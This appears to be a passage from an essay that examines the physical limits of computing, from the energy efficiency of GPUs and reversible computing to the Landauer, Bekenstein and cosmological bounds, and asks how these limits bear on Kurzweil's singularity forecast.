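An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or one for 7 × 10^−13 joules. This is 250 million times the cost of erasing one bit at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues list typical costs for the separate steps, here compared with the limit:

| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
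|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Most of the excess probably goes into charging wires. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, which has hardly changed as transistors have shrunk. Charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 10^−13 joules, or 34 million times the Landauer limit, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. A 2004 study found that wires already accounted for half the power chips used for switching, and Ho and colleagues think the share has risen since.

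Reliability also takes energy. The chance that heat will flip a bit is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. If *E* is only *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch on each clock cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Keeping errors below one a year would take about 61 *kT* per switch, or about 90 times the *kT* ln 2 limit.

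Each operation also involves far more transistors than the arithmetic needs. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of these transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, and even a third is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need.

Fetching data from outside the chip uses the most energy. Fetching a single 16-bit number from DRAM takes more than 100 times as much energy as an average operation on the H100, so reusing each number saves energy as well as time.

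### Koomey's law

Efficiency has nonetheless improved enormously. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. When he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, largely because Dennard scaling had ended. Efficiency now grows 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the old rate.

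AI chips have not restored the old pace of efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues report that the 32-bit efficiency of GPUs doubled every 2.7 years over about 15 years. The latest chips fit the same trend. Between NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold while rated power rose from 400 to 1,000 watts. Efficiency therefore grew 2.8-fold in four years, or a doubling every 2.7 years.

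Better transistors account for only part of the improvement in energy efficiency. According to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026), IBM's new "sub-1 nanometre" technology is up to 70% more efficient than the "2 nanometre" chip it presented in 2021. A 70% gain in five years would alone double efficiency every six and a half years, and IBM's technology may need another five years to reach the market.

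In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg expected chips to reach the Landauer limit around 2048 if Koomey's original rate continued. If efficiency instead doubled every 2.7 years from the H100's level, chips would reach the energy of one bit erasure per operation in the 2090s. Conventional chips would run into other obstacles much sooner.

### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues built a simple model of those obstacles. It adds the energy spent on switching transistors to the energy spent on charging wires:

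energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy per transistor switch and *N* the number of switches per operation. They assume that each switch charges one wire, with length *L* and capacitance *C* per unit of length, at voltage *V*. For each quantity, they chose a range of values that the best possible chip might reach:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
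| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 trillionths of a farad per centimetre |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Leakage sets the lowest voltage. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

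The team drew values from these ranges at random many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times as many parts, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency. In Ho and colleagues' own summary for Epoch AI, the remaining room is 50 to 1,000 times, roughly one standard deviation either side of the centre. At 2.7 years per doubling, starting from the H100's launch in 2022, this room would last as follows:

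| Remaining improvement | Doublings | Used up in about |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 5.6 | 2037 |
| 207 times | 7.7 | 2043 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 2049 |

The estimated limit could be too high or too low. It leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory, which makes it too high. But a comparison at 4 bits leaves more room for improvement, because real chips gain less from short numbers than the factor of 16 implies. The B200 performs about 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, and the model's limit is 470 times higher. The paper's range for wires alone also matches its formula only if the voltage is not squared. If the simulation contains the same error, the correct limit would be perhaps two or three times higher. None of this moves the date by more than a few years, since a factor of two shifts it by only 2.7 years.

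The limit on efficiency also limits the total saving. Free hardware would make computing 11 times cheaper than on an H100 in 2023, and adding a 207-fold gain in efficiency would make it about 2,200 times cheaper. If the full cost of computing halved every 1.7 years, it would reach this minimum around 2042, shortly before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Cheaper electricity would lower the minimum.

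The amount of computing available would still be vast. Ho and colleagues calculate that the energy the world now uses in a year could power about 10^35 16-bit operations on chips running at their central estimate of the efficiency limit, roughly ten billion times the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

### Computing without erasing

Ho and colleagues' limit assumes that a chip loses the energy stored on a wire each time the wire discharges. Reversible computing is meant to avoid both this loss and the Landauer limit by never erasing information.

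Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate takes two bits and gives a 1 only if both are 1. A result of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it. The Toffoli gate, a reversible alternative, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits.

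A long calculation with such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them. The computer copies its answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes roughly twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the intermediate results until they are cleared.

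Saving energy also takes a different kind of circuit. Suddenly connecting a wire to the power supply wastes ½*CV*², where *C* is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the supply instead raises its voltage gradually over a time *t*, much longer than *RC*, the loss is only:

energy lost ≈ *CV*² × *RC*/*t*

Here *R* is the resistance of the circuit. The supply can then recover the charge by lowering its voltage just as gradually. Engineers call such circuits adiabatic. Taking twice as long halves the loss, which is why *RENESIS* (2026), a description of a design tool for these circuits, calls the trade of speed for energy roughly one for one. *RENESIS* also counts the extra wires, unwanted outputs and steps for undoing calculations. A circuit can recover the energy of a bit only if it still has the information needed to undo it, so a design mistake that discards one bit wastes all the energy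 of the charge on its wire, not just *kT* ln 2.

For price-performance, the loss of speed matters most. To get ten times as much computing from the same power, an operator must cut the energy of each operation to a tenth, which means running each circuit at a tenth of its speed and using 100 times as many circuits. At present, the extra hardware would cost far more than the electricity saved. Hardware makes up about $30,000 of an H100's five-year cost of $33,000, so running an equivalent adiabatic chip at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity for the same work but require another $30,000 chip. Reversible computing becomes attractive only when chips are cheap compared with the power they use.

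A reversible computer does not escape the Landauer limit completely. Sandberg points out that it must still erase the bits it uses to correct errors, and must clear new memory before its first use.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as intended, but none reached a useful size. He mainly blames the inductor, the coil that stores the recovered energy between cycles. Nearly as much power flows in and out of an adiabatic chip as an ordinary chip consumes, so a coil that wastes a large part of it cancels the energy saving.

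DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which waste far less energy but have to be kept very cold. He calculates that one layer of them could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer, which is cold anyway, but that a B200 would need hundreds of layers. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* reported that the American start-up Vaire Computing had built a promising component for reversible chips, but that further demonstrations were still needed.

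### All the sunlight reaching Earth

The Landauer limit matters more in the very long run. Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of about 1.74 × 10^17 watts. If computers spent all of it on erasing bits at the room-temperature limit, they could erase:

1.74 × 10^17 ÷ 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 6 × 10^37 bits per second

Epoch AI's sales figures allow a rough estimate of today's total. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. At roughly a trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, those chips provide about 2 × 10^23 bit-operations per second. Adding chips sold in earlier years and in 2026, when sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, brings the total to something like 10^24. The table below assumes that each bit-operation erases one bit, and shows when the total would reach three ceilings if it kept doubling every nine months, as it has recently, or doubled every nineteen months, as it would if spending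 grew only as fast as the economy.

| Ceiling | Bit-operations per second | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's electricity, conventional chips at Ho and colleagues' limit | 2 × 10^28 | 2037 | 2049 |
| All sunlight, the same chips | 8 × 10^32 | 2049 | 2074 |
| All sunlight, Landauer limit | 6 × 10^37 | 2061 | 2099 |

Sandberg's older figures give almost the same final date. He estimated that the world's computers performed about 10^20 operations per second in the mid-2010s, with capacity doubling every 18 months. At that rate, capacity would reach 6 × 10^37 operations per second soon after 2100. Real arithmetic erases more than one bit per bit-operation. If it erased a thousand, computing would reach the last ceiling seven to sixteen years earlier.

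So total computing on Earth can't keep growing near its present pace beyond this century unless reversible computers replace conventional ones. Like budget limits, these ceilings restrict total computing but don't necessarily stop price-performance from rising.

### Will computing use up the world's electricity?

Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, expects energy limits to stop Kurzweil's singularity much sooner. He starts from 2013, when the internet held 1,000 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and used the output of 30 nuclear power plants. He takes this to be 2% of the world's electricity, so the whole supply would equal 1,500 plants. In his projection, information doubles every year, and the internet needs 990 plants in 2045 and all 1,500 in 2062.

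This forecast is inconsistent. The number of plants grows by 30 a year, from 30 in 2013 to 990 in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062, while the information doubles every year, reaching 1,000 × 2^32 exabytes by 2045. The appendix doesn't resolve the mismatch, because its code for this scenario has no equation for electricity and stops in 2030. The code also makes information grow as e^(2*t*), doubling about every four months, while the text gives a doubling time of one year in some places and two in others.

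If electricity use had doubled every year along with information, it would have gone from 2% to 100% of the world's supply in less than six years, by 2019. Lahoz-Beltra's forecast instead adds 30 power plants a year, which requires the energy used per exabyte to fall about 130-million-fold by 2045. He says the forecast assumes current technology, but his figures imply this enormous improvement. The growth of information therefore does not support his date of 2062. Stored information is also a poor guide to energy use, because a disk keeps its data with the power off.

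His straight line would have put the internet at 390 plants in 2025. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres, where most of this computing happens, used only 485 terawatt-hours that year, the output of about 55 one-gigawatt plants running continuously. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and 565 for 2026.

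Ritchie (2026), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2025 and AI alone at about 0.5%. Data centres use 5% of the electricity in the United States and more than 20% in Ireland. The IEA expects their consumption to roughly double by 2030, to around 3% of the world total. If their share kept doubling every five years, it would approach 100% by about 2055. Lahoz-Beltra's date could therefore be close, but only if the growth projected for five years continued for another 25.

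Local power shortages are already slowing data centre construction. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the grids there can supply.

If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the electricity they need almost doubles each year. At that rate, AI would go from using 0.5% of the world's electricity to using all of it in about eight years, so the recent growth of AI computing cannot continue for long under these conditions.

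## Does unlimited information require unlimited energy?

The limits on today's chips leave open whether some other kind of computer could keep improving for ever. A more general argument concludes that none could:

1. Information exists only in physical systems, which have to hold and process it.
2. Holding a bit, or performing an operation on it, takes some minimum amount of energy.
3. People can only ever reach a finite amount of energy.
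4. Therefore the amount of information cannot grow without bound.

Kurzweil relies on a version of this idea when he rejects growth curves that reach infinity, on the grounds that matter and energy are apparently finite. The premise about physical systems is sound, because a system with *N* distinguishable states can store log₂ *N* bits, so more information always requires more states.

The premise about minimum energy is much weaker. Storing or processing a bit requires energy but need not use it up, while erasing a bit turns energy into heat. None of the three has a fixed minimum energy. The energy needed to store a bit falls as the computer gets larger, the energy to process it falls as the computer gets slower, and the energy to erase it falls as the surroundings get colder. So the argument works only if something also limits how large or slow the computer can be, or how cold its surroundings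 can get.

### How fast energy can compute

An operation changes one state into a distinguishable one, such as a 0 into a 1. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change. A quantum state usually combines several energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from the original only when the components are far enough out of phase.

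The simplest case has two equal components with energies 0 and 2*E*, so the average energy is *E*. After a time *t* they are out of step by an angle of 2*Et*/*ħ*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. When the angle reaches half a turn, or π, the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one:

*t* = π*ħ*/2*E*

Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that no other combination with the same average energy changes faster. Earlier limits used the spread of energies instead of the average. That left a loophole, because the spread can be as large as you like while the average stays fixed. Their result, the Margolus–Levitin bound, is usually written as a limit on speed:

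operations per second ≤ 2*E*/(π*ħ*)

Here *E* is the system's energy above its lowest possible energy. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second. Margolus and Levitin give half that figure for a computer, because a system that runs through a long series of different states can change state only half as often as one that alternates between two.

The bound limits the rate of computing but not the total number of operations. A reversible computer can recover the energy after each operation and use it again, so in principle it could perform any number of operations with a single joule, given enough time.

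### A one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd of MIT applied the bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counts all its mass as energy, which by *E* = *mc*² is 9.0 × 10^16 joules. Its top speed is therefore:

2 × 9.0 × 10^16 ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10^−34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

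Parallel processing makes no difference to this total. If *N* processors share the energy equally, each runs at 1/*N* of the speed.

To reach this speed, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 590 million degrees. The radiation could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, each changing some 10^19 times a second. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to radiate its errors away through its surface, which is possible only if fewer than one operation in ten billion goes wrong. Even then, this would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 of electricity would supply that much power for less than 10^−16 seconds.

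He also estimates how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute with its mass left intact. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons changed it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second.

Kurzweil's fitted formula passes both figures this century. The speed of the ultimate laptop is 10^50.73, so the formula reaches it for $1,000 when:

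6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11 = 50.73

The power of 3.4 must then equal 10.29, which gives:

year = 1900 + 100 × ln 10.29 ÷ ln 3.4 ≈ 2090

The table compares this with steady growth from the Google computer of 2023, the last machine on Kurzweil's chart:

| $1,000 buys the speed of | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (10^40) | 2075 | 2138 | 2169 |
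| Lloyd's ultimate laptop (5.4 × 10^50) | 2090 | 2185 | 2230 |

These dates are not sensitive to the details. If one of Kurzweil's calculations takes a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations, the formula reaches the ultimate laptop's speed four years earlier. A $1,000 computer could weigh more than a kilogram, but this would delay the limit only slightly, because the formula implies that by 2118 $1,000 will buy the maximum speed of a computer with the mass of the Earth.

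Lloyd estimated in 2000 that if Moore's law continued at one doubling every two years, computers would match the performance of the ultimate laptop in about 250 years. He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

### Does energy alone set the speed?

Lloyd's calculation assumes that each operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that operations don't have to do this.

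In Jordan's design, part of the computer is a clock that counts completed operations. The clock would normally have one definite reading at a time, but Jordan spreads the quantum state over a range of readings as wide as the whole calculation, with idle steps added at both ends. The state then moves along the clock like a broad wave and passes through only about three fully distinguishable states (before, during and after the calculation), however many operations the calculation contains. Such a broad wave has very little energy, so the number of operations per second per joule grows in proportion to the length of the calculation.

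I would not read this as a route to unlimited speed, and neither does Jordan.

 

With interactions of fixed strength, Jordan's computer needs less energy as the calculation gets longer, but it does not run faster. Running ever faster would require ever stronger interactions between its parts, and whether the design could withstand noise is an open question. Jordan thinks that unlimited speed "seems unlikely" and that speed is limited if there is a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed.

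A rough calculation supports him. If bits sit 0.2 nanometres apart, like atoms in a solid, light takes about 7 × 10^−19 seconds to travel between neighbours, so they can interact at most about 1.5 × 10^18 times a second. A kilogram of matter with 10^25 bits could then perform roughly 10^43 operations per second. Kurzweil's formula passes that speed around 2080, so the curve fails this century for ordinary matter even if energy sets no limit.

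### Storage depends on size as well as energy

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information an object can contain:

bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

*R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, *E* is its total energy including its mass, and *c* is the speed of light. Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the idea came from imagining an object falling into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the hole gains energy and therefore entropy. If the object held more information than the bound allows, total entropy could fall, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

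For a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate of what its radiation could hold. A black hole reaches the bound exactly. A kilogram crushed into a black hole would keep its energy and top speed, but its radius would be 1.5 × 10^−27 metres and its memory only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about as much as 130 of today's 36-terabyte disk drives hold.

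Because the bound contains *R*, it does not give a minimum energy per bit. Radiation in a box shows how the same energy can hold more information. Its capacity is proportional to:

*V*^(1/4) × *E*^(3/4)

where *V* is the volume of the box. With the energy fixed, a box 16 times as large holds twice as many bits, and one 10,000 times as large holds ten times as many. The same energy can form more photons in the larger box, each with a longer wavelength and less energy. If the box can grow for ever, so can its capacity. The price is speed, because the Margolus–Levitin bound for the whole box stays the same. Twice as many bits can each change only half as often, and signals take longer to cross.

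A region of fixed size could not hold unlimited information, even with unlimited energy. Too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole, whose information capacity depends on its surface area. The holographic bound, introduced by the physicists Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind, limits storage to about 10^69 bits per square metre of surface. A one-litre sphere could therefore hold at most 7 × 10^67 bits, and at that limit it would contain seven times the mass of the Earth. Unlimited storage requires unlimited space, but given that space, a finite amount of energy could be enough.

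The Bekenstein bound has survived several proposed counterexamples. The physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided by *n* metal shells, with a single photon in one of the spaces between them. Adding shells gives the photon more places to be, so its location can encode more information without raising its energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells need enough charged particles to keep the light in, and that these particles have mass. When their mass is included, the bound grows at least as fast as *n*⁴, while the information grows only as the logarithm of *n*. He accepted that the bound applies only to complete, isolated objects with weak gravity, and that it may not hold for large pieces of the universe.

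Physicists have also questioned what kind of information the bound covers. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that it is a universal limit on information "folklore". They tested the bound on messages from a stationary sender to an accelerating receiver, who can see only part of space and picks up extra noise. Ordinary bits and quantum bits stayed within the bound, but "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for identifying states, exceeded it unless both the sender and the receiver were restricted. The result matters for quantum communication theory, but it gives no way to store more ordinary data.

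### Errors make long calculations cost energy

Even a reversible computer has to erase the bits it uses to correct errors, unless it can store them for ever. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, work out how many fresh, blank bits this takes. If a fraction *ε* of operations goes wrong, the number of blank bits needed is at least about:

*ε* log₂(1/*ε*) per operation

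An error rate of one in a billion operations uses up one blank bit for every 33 million operations. Erasing those bits takes little energy, but the total grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. At any fixed temperature and error rate, a finite supply of energy therefore allows only a finite number of operations. Endless computing on finite energy would need the temperature to keep falling, so that each erasure uses less energy than the last.

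### Dyson's endless thought

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson considers how life might exploit the falling temperature of a universe that expands for ever. He assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, and that a suitable copy at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed. Each thought would then take half the energy, so the copy's power use would fall to a quarter. If the energy per thought falls quickly enough, an endless series of thoughts can use a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to one.

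Cooling and slowing down are not enough by themselves, because the waste heat has to escape. The heat a creature produces falls as the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls as the cube. Below a certain temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it.

Dyson's solution is hibernation. The creature thinks for only part of the time but radiates heat all the time. Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to *t*^(−*α*), where *t* is the age of the universe, and the share of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Then:

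total thinking ∝ ∫ *t*^(−2*α*) d*t*

total energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−3*α*) d*t*

If *α* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the total amount of thinking is infinite but the total energy used is finite. In Dyson's example, where *α* is 3/8, a society as complex as humanity in 1979 would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to last forever, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

Memory is a harder problem because a finite number of atoms can hold only a finite number of digital bits, so an immortal society would eventually have to erase old records. Dyson suggests storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, and measuring it to more decimal places as the universe expands. The capacity of such a memory grows as the logarithm of time. *Scientific Eschatology* supports the principle that a finite amount of energy spread through an ever-growing volume has no upper limit on its entropy.

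If Dyson is right, finite energy could still yield unlimited information. But his scheme does not allow exponential growth to last. With *α* at 3/8, total thinking grows as *t*^(1/4), so it doubles only when the universe becomes 16 times as old.

### A lowest temperature

Dyson wrote before astronomers found, in the late 1990s, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that the acceleration defeats his plan. If a constant dark energy drives it, every observer has a horizon, beyond which objects recede faster than light. The horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature, much as a black hole does. A creature could get colder than this radiation only by running a refrigerator, which takes energy. The energy needed to erase a bit therefore stops falling, and a finite supply of energy again allows only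 a finite number of erasures.

Krauss and Starkman also think that Dyson's plan would fail in any other expanding universe. Matter thins out so quickly that machines could collect only a finite amount of energy, even in infinite time. The alarm clocks that end each hibernation would use energy and eventually break. A finite computer also has a finite number of states, so even a perfectly reversible one would end up repeating itself. This last objection is less decisive than the one based on a lowest temperature, because Dyson's memory would store information in the angles between stars and so use expanding space as part of the memory. They call the limits more philosophical than practical, since they would take more than 10^50 years to matter.

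### The 600-year limit on Moore's law

*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) calculates how much energy machines could collect if they spread out at nearly the speed of light, converted all the matter they met into radiation and beamed it home. Only machines within half the distance to the horizon can send anything back, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space stretches the radiation on its way, so it loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The energy that arrives is therefore 1/64 of the total within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

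The lowest temperature depends on the expansion rate *H*:

*T* = *ħH*/2π*k* ≈ 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero

Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at this temperature gives the largest number of bits that anyone could ever process:

3.5 × 10^67 ÷ (*kT* ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10^120

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show how they get this figure from the total number of bits, but counting up from a single bit reproduces it. Reaching the total takes log₂(1.35 × 10^120) ≈ 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. Leaving computers scattered through space to do the work locally does not help. They lose contact with home too soon, so together they could process only about a sixth as many bits.

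The 600-year estimate is too long because it starts from one bit. The world's computers already perform roughly 10^24 bit-operations per second. If each operation processes one bit and the rate doubles every 18 months, they would use up the total in about 440 years. If the rate keeps doubling every nine months, as it has recently, they would take about 220 years.

The limit would arrive even sooner than these dates. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, 10^30 times the lowest temperature. Erasing bits at 2.7 degrees would cut the total to about 10^90 and the time from 440 years to 290. Most of the energy would also take billions of years to arrive. The calculation gives a limit no technology could pass, but it is not a useful forecast. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* noted at the time that the chip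 industry expected Moore's law to break down within a decade or two.

Growth under Kurzweil's formula would reach the energy limit much sooner, because it accelerates. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, 3.5 × 10^67 joules could support at most about 2 × 10^101 operations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2139.

### Which version of the argument holds

If dark energy is constant, finite energy limits information, because the acceleration limits both the space people can reach and how low a temperature they can use. Nobody yet knows what dark energy is. If it weakens over time, *H* falls and the lowest temperature falls with it. Computers might then perform an infinite number of computations on finite energy, which *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls Dyson's condition. Krauss and Starkman mention a more speculative escape, in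 which a civilisation creates new universes and moves information into them.

The argument against endless exponential growth relies on much less cosmology. Nothing travels faster than light, so in *t* years people can spread through a sphere with a radius of at most *t* light years. The holographic bound limits the information in that sphere to an amount proportional to its surface area, and therefore to *t*², which any exponential eventually overtakes. If the 1,000 exabytes on the internet in 2013 doubled every sixteen months, they would pass this limit after about 380 years, when the whole sphere would be a black hole. A limit on the total also limits price-performance, because a dollar cannot buy more computing than exists.

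None of these limits comes close to stopping growth by 2045. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10^24 calculations per second that year, and a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform four quadrillion times as many. His formula cannot hold until 2100, but a steady doubling every sixteen months could do so without breaking any known law of physics.

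## How much room is left, and how much a singularity would need

Kurzweil (2007) argued that the physical limits are too distant to matter. He told an audience that limits exist "but they're not very limiting", and gave the example of a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits, which he expected to be 100 billion times as powerful as a human brain.

The example leaves out heat. If a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimates, the cube would perform 10^27 calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the cube would give off about three megawatts, and it is smaller than a golf ball. It could only work as a reversible computer, which nobody has built at a useful size. Kurzweil could still be right that there is enough room, even if he is wrong about the cube.

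### From a 2026 chip to the limits

NVIDIA lists the speed of its Rubin processor, now in full production, as 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of these processors. That comes to about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, counting all the power the site uses.

| Limit | What it applies to | 2026 | At the limit | Factors of ten left | Doublings left |
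|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional chips | A device: 4-bit operations per joule | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Landauer limit at room temperature | A device: 4-bit operations per joule | 1.4 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^19 | 6.7 | 22 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth, at the Landauer limit | The planet: bit-operations per second | 10^24 | 6 × 10^37 | 13.8 | 46 |
| Ordinary matter | A device: operations per second per kilogram | 3.5 × 10^16 | 10^40 | 23.5 | 78 |
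| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | A device: operations per second per kilogram | 3.5 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 34.2 | 114 |

The Landauer row depends on how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about ten for 8-bit numbers, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. The table assumes five for 4-bit numbers. The last two rows assume that a Rubin processor weighs a kilogram. If that is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer changes by only one order of magnitude out of 23 or 34.

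The rows can't be added together because the sunlight row already includes the gain from more efficient chips, which accounts for about half of its fourteen factors of ten. The other half comes from giving computers ten million times as much power as AI uses today. Forethought allows only five factors of ten for extra energy on Earth because it doesn't assume computers get all the sunlight.

If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the conventional limit around 2049 and the Landauer limit around 2086. The 2049 date is six years later than the central estimate from the H100, mainly because 4-bit arithmetic leaves more room for improvement. Of the two dates, only 2049 is near 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity.

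### The limits that constrain chips now

A table of ultimate limits can overstate how much room is left, because engineers usually run into other limits first. Markov (2014), in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, sorted the known limits by how tightly they constrain real chips. He dismissed the bounds of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman as too loose to affect practical computers. Those bounds gave Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, respectively, by his reckoning, while the chip industry's own roadmap gave it 10 to 20.

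Some apparent limits can be avoided. By the usual rule of optics, the 193-nanometre light in chip-printing machines can't form a spot smaller than about 69 nanometres. But manufacturers used it for chips as advanced as the "14 nm" generation, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image matched the intended design.

Wires are a harder problem. Making a copper wire thinner raises its resistance, while making it taller or wider raises its capacitance with neighbouring wires, and either change slows the signal. Markov reports that 50% to 80% of the logic gates in fast chips did no calculation and only passed signals along wires. A signal could no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle.

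He also highlights a limit on parallel computing that Fisher published in 1988. Suppose processors sit on a flat grid and each can signal only its neighbours at each step. After *t* steps, a result can depend on roughly *t*² processors, each of which has done at most *t* steps, so the total work behind it is at most about *t*³. In three dimensions the total is *t*⁴. A calculation with *T* steps therefore takes at least about:

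*T*^(1/3) steps on a flat chip, or *T*^(1/4) in a solid block

A calculation with a trillion operations takes at least 10,000 time steps on the flat chip and 1,000 in the block, no matter how many processors there are. Stacking therefore helps, but much less than one would expect from the number of extra processors.

Fisher's limit restricts how quickly one large calculation can finish but does little to restrict the number of separate calculations. It would therefore slow a single enormous mind much more than it would a large population of ordinary ones.

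### What the remaining room could hold

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the best quantitative case that there is enough room. They estimate that physical limits would allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth. They use a rounded figure of 10^23 operations a year for one human brain, so this could run 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive. They conclude that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century.

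Performing 10^40 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^32 per second, would take a large but not absurd amount of energy. The best conventional chips would need about 40% of all the sunlight reaching Earth, while chips at the Landauer limit would need about a quarter more than the world's present electricity supply. Erdil and Besiroglu also underestimate the sunlight reaching Earth. Their figure of 4.4 × 10^16 watts is a quarter of the true value.

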